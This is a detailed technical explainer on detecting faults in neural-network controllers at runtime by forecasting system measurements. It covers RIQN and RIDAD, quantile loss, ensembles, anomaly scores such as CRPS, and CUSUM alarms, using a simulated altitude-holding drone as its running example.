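# Runtime anomaly detection for learned controllers by forecasting future system features

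## Learned controllers, changed dynamics and the idea of a forecasting monitor

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps observations of a system to control actions. Engineers train these controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft, often in simulation, but a controller that works well in training can behave unpredictably when conditions differ from those it was trained on. Runtime anomaly detection means detecting this mismatch while the controller is running, early enough for a person or a simpler backup system to take over. Some monitors do this with a second model trained to forecast how the system's measurements normally change over time, and raise an alarm when the actual measurements differ too much from the forecast.

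Suppose a neural network controls a small unmanned aircraft, and its only task is to hold an altitude of 300 metres. Ten times a second, the network reads altitude, vertical speed, pitch angle (how far the nose points up), pitch rate and airspeed, then sets the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. If the aircraft drops to 298 metres, the network commands nose up, the aircraft climbs, and the next readings show a steeper pitch and a rising altitude. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's actions affect its later readings. The system's dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action, with some randomness from gusts.

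A controller trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a reward, helps to generate its own future inputs, because every action alters the state that follows. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) contrasts this with an image classifier, whose mistake on one photograph does not affect the next. This difference changes what a monitor should examine. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) takes this to be the transition, meaning a state, the action taken there and the state that came next.

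### Faults that leave every reading plausible

Suppose the aircraft's altimeter starts to read too high, and the error grows by a centimetre at every step. Ordinary sensor noise is larger than a centimetre, so no single step looks odd. The controller relies on this altimeter and lowers the nose just enough to keep the reading at 300, so the altimeter trace looks normal while the aircraft sinks six metres a minute. A lasting disagreement between two sensors reveals the fault. A separate vertical-speed sensor shows a slight, steady descent, but the altitude reading never comes down.

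Suppose a worn elevator linkage delivers half the deflection that the controller commands. A four-degree command, which used to produce a pitch rate of two degrees a second, now produces one. Four-degree commands and pitch rates of one degree a second both occur on every normal flight, but not in that sequence. The fault is visible in the log only because the log includes the command. Mittag and colleagues point out that under an actuator fault the executed action can differ from the recorded one, and their detector uses the recorded one. The controller also masks the fault, since it keeps correcting until the aircraft is back at 300 metres. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tests fault detectors on a helicopter model under feedback control, gives this as the reason why faults are harder to detect in a closed loop.

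Wind can do the same even when every part of the aircraft is intact. In a steady downdraught, the aircraft needs a nose-up pitch to fly level, whereas before it held that pitch only in a climb. A check that looks at pitch and vertical speed together could catch this, but it would miss a delay in the data link. Mittag and colleagues simulate such a delay by replacing each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed state is still one that normal operation produces, so detectors that score how common a state is remain "blind" to the change.

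Real faults also tend to persist. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes the same systematic error in successive readings, and argue that earlier benchmarks relied too heavily on noise drawn independently at each step. Conditions also persist during normal operation. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that a car's vision model trains on shuffled images from all weathers but meets a single weather on a given trip. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rewards of a fixed controller on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, over 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and found that they stayed correlated for hundreds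 of steps. A monitor that treats readings as independent draws therefore misrepresents normal behaviour even when there is no fault.

### Four things a monitor might detect

People who build monitors use "anomaly" for at least four things: an unusual observation, changed dynamics, falling performance and upcoming task failure.

An unusual observation is a reading, or a set of simultaneous readings, that rarely or never occurred in training, such as the view through an iced-over camera. A change in dynamics is a change in how states follow one another. Nasvytis and colleagues make a similar distinction based on cause. Their "sensory" anomalies change what the controller observes but not the environment's dynamics, while "semantic" anomalies change the dynamics themselves, as a change in gravity would. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*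 (2025) uses the same division, with night-time operation as a sensory shift and a change in tyre friction as a semantic one.

A sensory anomaly can also look like changed dynamics to a monitor that receives only the measurements. When the altimeter drifts, no observation is unusual, but the measurements no longer follow from one another as they did before. The controller also acts on the false reading, which changes the aircraft's path. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) accordingly includes sensor faults in its benchmark, alongside wind, gravity and altered components. The paper uses "out-of-distribution dynamics" to mean dynamics that differ from those behind the training data.

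A monitor for falling performance needs only the results. Greenberg and Mannor test only the rewards, which score how well the task is going, and need no model of the environment. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) starts from a controller with a guaranteed bound on its expected cost under training conditions, and flags a shift when the costs in operation violate the bound. By design, a tailwind that alters the aircraft's dynamics without hurting task performance would set off no alarm. The drawback is that a fault can be detected late, since a worn elevator may have no effect on the score in calm air and lower it only when the first strong gust arrives.

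Task failure is also distinct from anomaly, since many anomalies are harmless and an imperfect controller can fail when nothing is anomalous. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, which is less likely to crash if it overlooks a distant bird of an unknown breed than if it overlooks a nearby tree. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that pure novelty detectors trigger on any unfamiliar situation, including those the controller can handle. Their monitor, FIPER, predicts failure only when unfamiliar observations coincide with high uncertainty in the controller's proposed actions. Monitors also differ in timing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its monitor, Sentinel, detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

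### Scores, delays and false alarms

Most monitors compute an anomaly score at every step. The score is meant to rise when behaviour departs from nominal, meaning behaviour under the training conditions. To test a monitor, researchers inject a fault at a known moment and look at the scores. Here are ten steps of an imaginary flight in which the elevator jams at step 7.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
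|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | fault | fault | fault | fault |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Four faulty steps and six normal ones make 24 pairs, and the faulty step scores higher in all of them except step 7 against step 4. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or 0.96, while random guessing would give 0.5.

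The AUROC of 0.96 doesn't depend on a threshold, but an alarm needs one. With a threshold of 0.45, the monitor fires at steps 4, 8, 9 and 10. The false alarm rate, the share of normal steps with an alarm, is one in six, or 17%. The detection delay, the time from the start of the fault to the next alarm, is one step. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but lengthens the delay to two steps. At 0.95 the monitor never fires, although its AUROC is still 0.96. Mittag and colleagues record such a miss as if the alarm came at the last step of the episode, so a long average delay in their results may mean that the detector often missed the fault. In their experiments, the detector with the best average AUROC also had the longest average delay, because its threshold was set to its highest score on held-out normal data.

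Some papers report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which combines ranking and threshold in a single number. It is the share of normal steps that score above a threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps. In the imaginary flight, catching 95% of the four faulty steps means catching all four. A threshold of 0.4 does this, and one normal step in six again scores above it.

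For a monitor that runs ten times a second, a false alarm rate of 1% of steps means about six false alarms a minute on a healthy aircraft, if they come singly. Greenberg and Mannor instead limit the probability of any false alarm within a fixed number of episodes. This is a much stricter requirement, and the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

### Prediction failure and its ancestry

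Danesh and Fern call the principle behind forecasting monitors "anomaly detection by prediction failure". A model learns from nominal runs to forecast later measurements from earlier ones. In operation, the monitor compares each forecast with the actual measurement and converts the difference into an anomaly score. The forecast quantity, or feature, can be a raw reading such as pitch rate or a derived one such as the altitude lost over the next second. After a four-degree command on the worn elevator, the model forecasts a pitch rate near two degrees a second, so a reading of one is evidence of a fault even though it is a common value.

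The strength of the evidence depends on how predictable the system was at that moment. A two-metre error that would be alarming in smooth air is routine in turbulence. Mittag and colleagues object more generally that a large prediction error may come from an abnormal transition or from one that is merely hard for a model of limited capacity to predict. This is one reason to forecast a spread of possible values (a predictive distribution) instead of a single number. Nasvytis and colleagues object that a model of this kind will fail to detect a persistent error that barely affects each transition. The altimeter fault is such a case, with a prediction error of about one centimetre at each step. Danesh and Fern suggest that slow faults may require forecasts further ahead. Another option is to add up the small prediction errors over many steps.

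The oldest ingredient is adding up errors over time, as in the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. The test keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds its target, minus a small allowance. It resets the total to zero if it would go negative, and signals when the total passes a limit. Bourazas, in lecture slides on statistical process control, contrasts CUSUM with charts that judge each observation alone. Those charts detect large abrupt shifts well but ignore the recent history that would reveal a small lasting one. With a miss of one centimetre a step and an allowance of half a centimetre, the altimeter's total grows by half a centimetre a step on average and reaches a limit of 50 centimetres after about 100 steps, or ten seconds. Common versions of the test assume that measurements are independent, but those in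 HalfCheetah are correlated over long stretches of time.

Control engineers introduced the comparison with a model, subtracting the model's prediction from the sensor reading to get a difference called a residual. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains that the residual is ideally zero when the system is working normally. Because models and sensors are both inexact, a statistical test decides when it has changed significantly. Alan Willsky reviewed the field as early as 1975 in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems*, including tests on a filter's "innovations", the gaps between its predictions and the measurements. The physical models in this tradition come from engineers who know the equations, but recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, can learn a model from data.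 In 2015, Malhotra and colleagues, whom Danesh and Fern list among their predecessors, used such a network to forecast time series and found anomalies from the distribution of its errors.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded some of the work on applying this to learned controllers through its Assured Autonomy programme. The programme aimed for "continual assurance", which DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a Pentagon synopsis, defines as assurance given provisionally at design time and then monitored, updated and evaluated as the system and its environment evolve. The first phase, which DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes, ended with trials on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle. During taxi tests, run-time methods detected when the aircraft's camera feed was noisy or obscured and stopped the aircraft until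 it could continue safely.

The software company Galois led a team in the programme with Oregon State, Purdue and Rice universities and the University of Texas at Austin. Galois' *Assured Learning* sets out a plan to train networks with provable properties, generate tests for them automatically, and monitor them in operation. For the monitoring, the team chose Copilot, a language that Galois created with NASA. The software is meant to inform the user or change its own behaviour when an assumption made at design time no longer holds. Danesh and Fern worked at Oregon State. Assured Autonomy's *RIDAD*, a forecasting monitor, lists Danesh as its contact and acknowledges the programme's support.

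### Checking a forecast and warning from one

A forecast can trigger an alarm in two different ways. At step 100, the aircraft's model forecasts the altitude at step 110. The prediction horizon, Δ, is the time between making a forecast and the moment it refers to, which here is ten steps, or one second. Suppose nearly all the sampled values lie between 298 and 302 metres.

In a forecast check, the monitor stores this forecast until step 110 and compares it with the altimeter. A reading of 295 raises the alarm. The alarm concerns the present. It means the last second did not go as it would have in a normal flight, though 295 metres may be quite safe. Danesh and Fern use forecasts this way, and so does Assured Autonomy's tool.

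With a forecast warning, the monitor raises the alarm as soon as it forecasts a problem. For example, if the aircraft is descending towards a ridge at step 100 and a fifth of the forecast samples for step 110 are below the minimum safe height, the alarm comes at step 100, before anything has gone wrong. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of this type for robots. Before the robot carries out the actions that the controller proposes, the monitor forecasts their outcome and estimates the risk of failure in that outcome. A separate detector estimates the risk in the current scene.

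The two uses make opposite demands on the model. A check benefits from a model that has learned only normal flight, because a faulty aircraft's measurements then differ from the forecast. A warning needs a forecast that is accurate even when the aircraft is faulty. If the elevator is worn, a model of the healthy aircraft may forecast a recovery that the real one cannot make, and the monitor then gives no warning, unless recent readings already show the fault or the training data included similar faults. Liu and colleagues train their detector on failed runs as well as successful ones. A check cannot fire until a measurement has departed from its forecast, which may be too late after a sudden failure close to the ground. Predicting task failure does not strictly require a forecast of the system's state. FIPER, the monitor of Römer and colleagues, uses the novelty of recent observations and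 the uncertainty in the controller's planned actions.

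## How a forecasting monitor turns predictions into an alarm

Oregon State's RIDAD tool and the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which Danesh and Fern published in 2021, both draw samples from a learned forecast and compare them with the actual reading. Most of the detail below comes from RIQN because it has a paper and public code. RIDAD adds a choice of scoring methods and the option to forecast a total over a period.

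### Training on normal runs

The forecasting model is trained on recordings of the finished controller running under nominal conditions. For each of seven simulated systems, Danesh and Fern ran one trained controller 10,000 times and kept the sequence of observations from each run. The training data include no faulty runs, so nobody has to list the possible faults beforehand. The drawback is that the model treats whatever those runs contained as normal. If every recorded flight took place in calm air, a windy flight will look like a fault, and if the aircraft's elevator was already slightly worn, the model will treat that wear as healthy.

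The recordings also come from one particular controller, so the model learns how the aircraft moves while that controller flies it. If engineers retrain the controller to pitch more gently, the forecasts will be wrong even though the aircraft is fine, and they will need new recordings for the monitor.

Danesh and Fern train a separate network for each feature. The aircraft that holds an altitude of 300 metres would need five, one for each of its readings. Each network receives the past values of all five features and forecasts the next value of its own feature. The largest system in the paper, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, has 28 features, so it needs 28 networks.

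Each network contains a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer that combines its memory with the new reading at every step. Learned gates control how much of the old memory it keeps. The GRU in RIQN has 64 memory cells. Memory helps when the current readings leave something out. For example, the aircraft has no wind sensor, but the last few seconds of pitch and vertical speed reveal a steady downdraught, and a network with memory can allow for it. Danesh and Fern also tried a version that replaced the GRU with a fixed window of past readings, and it detected anomalies less well on both systems they tested.

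### The quantile loss

A network trained on squared error, the usual method, forecasts an average. To forecast a spread of values, RIQN uses a design from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to the distribution of a controller's future reward. The design relies on quantiles, where the τ-quantile of a quantity is the value it falls below with probability τ. For example, if the next pitch angle has a 90% chance of being below 5.3 degrees, its 0.9-quantile is 5.3 degrees.

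A network can learn to forecast a quantile if it is trained with a loss that penalises errors in one direction more than the other. Let δ be the actual value minus the forecast. The plain quantile loss is τ|δ| when the actual value is above the forecast and (1 − τ)|δ| when it is below. For a temperature forecast with τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 if the forecast is one degree too low and 0.1 if it is one degree too high. Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per degree when the actual value is higher and increases it by 0.1 per degree when the actual value is lower. These effects balance when 10% of actual values lie above the forecast and 90% below, so the expected loss is smallest when the forecast is the 0.9-quantile. More generally, if F(q) is the probability that the actual value is at most q, the slope of the expected loss at q is F(q) − τ, which is zero where F(q)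 = τ. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library, defines the quantile as the value that minimises this loss.

The plain loss has a sharp corner at zero error. The quantile Huber loss, which RIQN uses, rounds the corner off. Let w be τ when δ is zero or positive and 1 − τ when δ is negative, and let κ be the width of the rounded part. The loss is then

w × δ² / (2κ)  if |δ| ≤ κ

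w × (|δ| − κ/2)  if |δ| > κ

This would give one quantile per network. Dabney and colleagues get all of them from one network by making τ an input. For each training example, they draw a random τ between 0 and 1, give it to the network, and use the same τ to weight the loss. The trained network can then return the 0.1-quantile, the 0.5-quantile or any other. Given random values of τ, it produces samples from the predicted distribution, because a tenth of the draws have a τ above 0.9 and so land above the 0.9-quantile, half land below the median, and so on. The distribution is "implicit" because the network can produce values in the right proportions but has no formula for how probable a value is. The distribution doesn't have to be bell-shaped and can have two separate peaks. Leblanc (2025) uses a related quantile network to forecast a robot's next states for planning.

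Dabney and colleagues train their network on targets that depend partly on its own forecasts of later reward. RIQN is easier to train because its target is the next reading, which the recordings already contain.

Because of the rounding, the loss is a weighted squared error where errors are smaller than κ. The value that minimises it is an expectile, which is similar to a quantile but usually lies closer to the middle of the distribution. For a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 0.1-quantile is 0.1 but the 0.1-expectile is 0.25. In *models.py*, part of Danesh and Fern's public code, κ is 1. That is large for a feature such as the sine of a joint angle, which stays between −1 and 1, so a network trained this way would tend to forecast too narrow a spread.

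A more serious problem in the same file is that it gives the network a random τ but weights the loss with a fixed grid of values unrelated to it. Over many training examples, overestimates and underestimates then count almost equally whatever τ the network receives, which should pull all its samples towards one central value. The repository's example commands select a second version of the recurrent network, so the published results may not have been affected, but anyone who reuses the file should check the loss.

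### Sampling out to the horizon

The trained networks forecast one step ahead. To forecast ten steps ahead, the monitor feeds its own forecasts back in, which is called autoregressive sampling. For example, it uses the readings up to step 100 to draw one value of each feature for step 101. It then treats those values as if the sensors had reported them, updates the memory and draws step 102, and so on to step 110. Each pass produces one possible future, and the monitor repeats the process to produce a set of them. Danesh and Fern draw eight futures per model. In their tests, drawing four made detection worse, and drawing 32 or 128 took more computation without improving it.

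Errors can build up over successive forecasts. If the sampled pitch at step 101 is slightly unrealistic, the network has to forecast step 102 from a situation that the recordings never contained, and it will probably do worse there. Training only on real readings doesn't prepare the network for this. RIQN therefore uses scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015. During training, the network sometimes receives the recorded reading and sometimes its own sample, and the share of its own samples gradually grows. Danesh and Fern's (2021) code repository, *recurrent implicit quantile networks*, includes a linear and an exponential schedule. The method is a compromise because the target is still the recorded next reading, even though the substituted input describes a slightly different flight.

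Danesh and Fern also tested a variant called mean sampling. At each step, the monitor draws several samples, averages them and feeds only the average into the next step. This reduces the variation among predicted futures, sometimes too much. Suppose gusts change the pitch by an independent random amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and nothing corrects it. After ten steps, the true standard deviation is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6 degrees. The samples from mean sampling have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 degrees, because they include only the randomness of the last step. The average may also be a state that never occurs. For example, if a drone can pass a mast on the left or the right, the average path goes through the mast. Plain sampling detected anomalies better overall in Danesh and Fern's benchmark.

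### Using several models

A quantile network represents randomness in the system, such as gusts, but not uncertainty due to gaps in its training data. In a situation unlike anything in the recordings, it will still output a set of quantiles, and nothing in the training makes them spread out. Dabney and colleagues likewise say that their networks capture "intrinsic" uncertainty but not "parametric" uncertainty. In work on forecasting monitors, these are called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

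Danesh and Fern's remedy is to train an ensemble of five models on the same task and pool their forecasts. Each model has different starting weights and training settings. Where nominal data are plentiful, all five have fitted the same recordings and should agree. Elsewhere, they have to extrapolate and are likely to do so differently, so the pooled samples spread out. Each model contributes eight samples, so every forecast consists of 40. Ant has 28 features, so its five models require 140 networks in total.

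An ensemble of five models detected anomalies better than a single model on every system where Danesh and Fern compared the two. But Danesh and Fern did not tune the ensemble or measure how well disagreement among its models reflects gaps in what they have learned. Disagreement can miss errors because similar networks can make the same mistake with equal confidence.

### Separate networks and missing actions

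Giving each feature its own network lets the monitor show which feature's forecast failed. The drawback is that the monitor draws the features independently at each step. In Acrobot, a simulated two-link swinging arm, the observations include the cosine and sine of each joint angle, and their squares must add up to one. If both networks' predictions leave the angle uncertain, the monitor may draw the cosine of one angle and the sine of another. The next step of the forecast then starts from a pair of values that matches no possible position of the arm.

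The check has a similar problem when it scores each feature separately. Suppose a gust normally raises the pitch rate and lowers the airspeed together. A reading with a high pitch rate and a high airspeed would then be odd, but each value may be well within its own forecast, so a score that adds up the separate distances stays low. One remedy is to draw the features one after another, each depending on those already drawn. *Autoregressive Quantile Networks for Generative Modeling* (Ostrovski, Dabney and Munos, 2018) does this for images with quantile networks. A monitor built that way would account for the link between pitch rate and airspeed, but it would have to draw its features in sequence.

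RIQN also receives only observations, not the controller's actions. Mittag and colleagues explain that this can hide faults. If the controller might take different actions in similar states, a forecast that ignores the action has to cover the results of all of them, and a faulty result can fall inside that range. For example, the worn elevator produces a pitch rate of one degree per second instead of two after a four-degree command. If the controller sometimes gives two-degree commands in the same situation, a rate of one is normal there, and a forecast made without the command will include it. A model that also receives the four-degree command forecasts a rate near two, so the fault shows up as a forecast error.

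In Mittag and colleagues' experiments, adding the action to an otherwise identical detector helped only slightly, raising the AUROC by 0.010 and shortening the detection delay by about six steps. They suggest that this is because their controllers are almost deterministic, so the action is mostly predictable from the state. The benefit might be larger for controllers that act more randomly, but they did not test that.

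Actions also complicate longer forecasts, because a forecast ten steps ahead needs ten actions. For a forecast check, the monitor can wait and use the commands that the controller actually sent. A forecast warning has to come before those commands are sent, so the monitor would have to run the controller on each sampled future to get the actions.

### Forecasting a total over a period

According to Assured Autonomy, RIDAD can also forecast how much a feature will accumulate over a future period, such as the altitude the aircraft will lose during the next second. *anomaly_detection.py*, a script in Danesh and Fern's repository, offers three such quantities: the net change in the feature from the start to the end of the period, the sum of its absolute changes, and the net change divided by the number of steps. If an aircraft's nose swings up a degree and back down within a second, the net change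 is zero but the absolute changes add up to two degrees, so only the sum of absolute changes would reveal the swinging.

The network in this script forecasts the total directly from the starting observation, with a separate output for each action the controller could have taken there. It therefore uses the first action, which the published RIQN does not. Because it does not sample step by step, errors cannot build up from one sample to the next, and it needs only one evaluation, where autoregressive sampling to a horizon of ten needs ten. However, the total does not show when within the period something happened, and a short dip followed by a recovery can disappear from the net change.

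Totals are most useful for detecting slow faults. With the drifting altimeter, for instance, only the vertical-speed sensor shows the slight descent. Adding up its readings over 100 steps makes the signal from a steady descent 100 times as large, but the noise only 10 times as large if it is independent from step to step. Noise that persists over many steps would reduce this advantage.

The idea of forecasting a total comes from reinforcement learning, where a value function gives the total future reward to expect from a given state. A general value function does the same for any other signal, such as altitude lost or motor current. Sherstan (2020), in *Representation and General Value Functions*, treats each one as a predictive question, which specifies a way of behaving and a timescale as well as the signal. In the standard form, the answer is the expected value of

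c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

where c₁ is the signal one step ahead, c₂ the signal two steps ahead, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count less. With γ = 0.9 the sum looks roughly ten steps ahead. RIDAD's accumulated features differ in that every step up to the horizon counts fully and later ones not at all. The forecast is also a whole distribution where a general value function gives only an average. A monitor needs the distribution, since an average loss of two metres doesn't reveal whether a loss of four is unusual.

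Value functions are commonly trained by temporal-difference methods, which use one forecast to train another. The total over the next ten steps equals the signal at the next step plus the total over the nine steps after that, so the model can be updated at every step without waiting for all ten steps to finish. *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, 2024) extends these methods to fixed horizons like this one. The training code in *models.py* instead compares each forecast with a given target, which is simpler when complete recordings are available.

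Wong (2021), in *Intelligent Machine Reliability with General Value Functions*, also used general value functions, but to find faults directly. The paper presents an outlier detector for industrial machines, whose parts wear gradually and should be maintained before they break down. Like RIDAD, the detector learns only from regular operation. Wong compared it with nine existing methods.

### Scoring a reading against the samples

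Suppose that one second ago, in calm air, the monitor forecast the aircraft's current pitch angle with five samples: 4.6, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.3 degrees. If the sensor now reads 5.1 degrees, the distances to the samples are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and their average is 0.22. If it reads 6.5, the average distance is 1.5.

RIQN uses this mean absolute distance as its anomaly score. With several features, it sums their distances, so the units matter. A one-metre error in altitude counts as much as a one-degree error in pitch, and recording altitude in feet would more than triple its weight. The code can also keep only the largest of the features' scores. That helps when one sensor out of 28 fails and the other 27 would dilute its score, but it makes the alarm depend heavily on whichever feature is hardest to forecast.

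RIDAD's description lists k-nearest neighbours, local outlier factor and isolation forest as alternatives. The k-nearest-neighbour score uses only the distances to the closest samples, so it can detect a reading that falls between two peaks in the forecast. Suppose half the samples are at 2 degrees and half at 8, because the aircraft will either level off or keep climbing. Readings of 2 and 5 degrees both have a mean distance of 3 degrees from the samples, although no sample is near 5. The mean distance to only the nearest few samples is zero for the reading of 2 and 3 degrees for the reading of 5. The script sums the distances to the eight nearest samples, so it needs many more than eight in total. With exactly eight, the score is eight times the mean distance to all the samples.

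The local outlier factor compares how crowded the samples are around the reading with how crowded they are around its neighbours. A value near or below 1 means the reading fits in, and a large value means it lies in a much emptier place than its neighbours do. Only relative distances count, so scaling the forecast samples and the reading by the same factor doesn't change the score. This is a weakness when the forecast is extremely tight. If all the samples lie within a thousandth of a degree, a harmless difference of a hundredth can produce a very high score.

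An isolation forest builds trees by splitting the samples at random points until each sample is alone, and it gives a high score to values that take few splits to separate. The script builds ten trees from the samples at every step. All the splits fall between the lowest and highest samples, so every reading above the highest sample follows the same path through each tree. In the invented example, a pitch of 6.5 degrees would score the same as one of 65. Nasvytis and colleagues also use isolation forests in their own detector, but they fit one for each state dimension to statistics of past normal readings, without a forecast.

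It also matters whether a high score means normal or anomalous. Some of the script's scores are high for normal readings, and for these the script swaps the labels "normal" and "anomalous" before it calculates AUROC. It also swaps them for the isolation forest, but it has already taken the absolute value of that score, which in scikit-learn makes anomalies score higher. The swap would therefore make a good detector look worse than chance. RIQN's published score, the mean distance, avoids this problem. Danesh and Fern report that none of the other scores they tried in early trials was significantly better.

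### When the forecast is wide but correct

Mean distance can also score an ordinary reading higher than an abnormal one when the forecast is wide. Suppose the aircraft enters turbulence, and the monitor correctly forecasts a much wider range, with samples of 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8 degrees. The reading is 6, which is within that range. Its distances from the samples are 5, 2, 1, 1 and 2, which average 2.2. This is higher than the score for the 6.5 reading in calm air, even though that reading was well outside its forecast.

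The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure for judging forecasts, allows for spread. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the actual reading, it is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the mean distance, and the second subtracts half the average distance between the samples. For the calm forecast, the average over all 25 ordered pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself, is 0.272, so the correction is 0.136. The correction for the turbulent forecast is ten times as large, 1.36. The table gives the scores for all three readings, with two neighbours for the methods that use them.

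| Score | Calm, reading 5.1 | Calm, reading 6.5 | Turbulent, reading 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.22 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| Sum of distances to 2 nearest samples | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.67 | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| CRPS | 0.08 | 1.36 | 0.84 |

With CRPS, the faulty reading again has the highest score, but CRPS only partly corrects for turbulence. When the forecast distribution is exactly right, the mean distance averages E|X − X′| and the CRPS averages half of that, so both still rise in turbulence. Dividing the mean distance by E|X − X′| would remove this effect, and gives 0.81, 5.5 and 0.81 for the three readings. Like the local outlier factor, this ratio is too sensitive when the samples lie very close together.

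CRPS subtracts half the mean distance between pairs of forecast samples. This makes it a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the best average result by reporting the true distribution. If the score were only the mean distance from the samples to the reading, the best strategy would be to put every sample at the median, and using it to choose between models would favour forecasts that are too narrow. For a single forecast, however, the subtracted term is the same whatever the reading is, so CRPS can't separate the readings of 2 and 5 in the two-peaked example any better than mean distance to the reading can.

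In an ensemble, part of the spread may come from disagreement between models, which a monitor should treat as a warning sign. Suppose one model puts all its samples at 4, another puts all of its samples at 6, and the reading is 5. The mean distance from the samples to the reading is 1, but CRPS on the pooled samples is only 0.5, because the formula subtracts half the mean distance between samples, including distance caused by disagreement. Calculating CRPS for each model separately and then averaging gives 1. This method still adjusts for the spread within each model, but disagreement between models no longer lowers the score.

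Mittag and colleagues adjust for changing difficulty after computing the score. They record the average and standard deviation of the score at each time step of normal runs, and measure how far a new score is from the average for its step. This works when difficult moments come at the same point in every run, as a landing might, but it can't account for turbulence that arrives at a different time on each flight.

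### Adding scores up to an alarm

A single high score may be a glitch, so RIQN applies the CUSUM rule to the sequence of scores. At each step, the rule adds the new score to a running total and subtracts an allowance, which Danesh and Fern call the drift. The total never falls below zero.

In the invented example, suppose the drift is 0.4, the threshold is 2, and the score is the mean distance. Normal readings score 0.22, which is less than the drift, so the total stays at zero. When a fault raises the scores to 1.5, the total rises to 1.1 after one step and 2.2 after two, so the alarm sounds at the second step. A single bad reading would raise the total to 1.1, which would then fall by 0.18 at each normal step and return to zero after seven. Two bad readings with one normal reading between them would bring the total to 2.02, just enough to trigger the alarm.

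For a steady fault, the delay is roughly the threshold divided by the difference between the faulty score and the drift. A fault that raises the score only to 0.5 takes about 20 steps to detect, and one that leaves it below 0.4 never causes an alarm. Lowering the drift catches weaker faults but lets ordinary fluctuations add up. The results also depend heavily on which score is used. The turbulent reading, at 2.2 per step, would set off a false alarm on the second step. With CRPS and the same settings, the false alarm would come on the fifth step and the real alarm on the third. Raising the drift to 0.9 would remove the false alarm for these constant scores but delay the real one to the fifth step.

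Danesh and Fern set the drift to 0.0018 and the threshold to 0.01. These values suit only the scale of their scores. In the invented example, even a normal score of 0.22 would trigger an alarm immediately. Users of their repository can also choose a threshold based on an acceptable false positive rate. Conformal calibration similarly sets a threshold using held-out normal data, and gives a guarantee under stated assumptions.

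Nasvytis and colleagues base their case for accumulating scores on sequential hypothesis testing, which Abraham Wald developed to decide between two explanations from as few observations as possible. Wald's test compares how probable the data are under each explanation. A monitor trained only on normal runs cannot make this comparison because it has no model of the fault. Subtracting a fixed drift from a distance score is a practical substitute, but it lacks the optimality of Wald's test.

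Longer horizons also make successive scores overlap. A forecast from step 100 to step 110 and one from step 101 to step 111 share nine steps, so the same weather affects both. One strong gust can spoil ten forecasts in a row, and CUSUM will add up all ten errors as if each were new evidence. A drift and threshold that work for one-step forecasts may give many more false alarms at a horizon of ten, so engineers need to retune them on normal runs whenever they change the horizon.

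## Theory of the prediction horizon and of false alarm guarantees

A longer prediction horizon gives both faults and ordinary noise more time to move the system away from its forecast. A single-variable system is enough to show how the two effects compare, and whether a long forecast detects faults better than adding up one-step errors, as CUSUM does.

### The horizon trade-off in one variable

Let x be the aircraft's deviation from its intended pitch. In normal flight the controller removes a tenth of the deviation at every step, and gusts add a random amount w:

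x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t), with a = 0.9

The gusts are independent from step to step, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. From some step on, a fault adds a constant push b at every step, as a bent control surface might. The monitor's model includes the normal rule but not the push, so its best single forecast for Δ steps ahead is a^Δ·x(t).

One step after the forecast, the actual value differs from it by w + b. A step later that difference has shrunk to a(w + b), and a new w + b has joined it. After Δ steps the error is a sum of Δ such contributions, and the one that entered j steps ago has shrunk by a factor of a^j. If the fault began at least Δ steps ago, every contribution includes the push, and summing the geometric series gives

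mean error = b(1 − a^Δ)/(1 − a)

variance of the error = σ²(1 − a^(2Δ))/(1 − a²)

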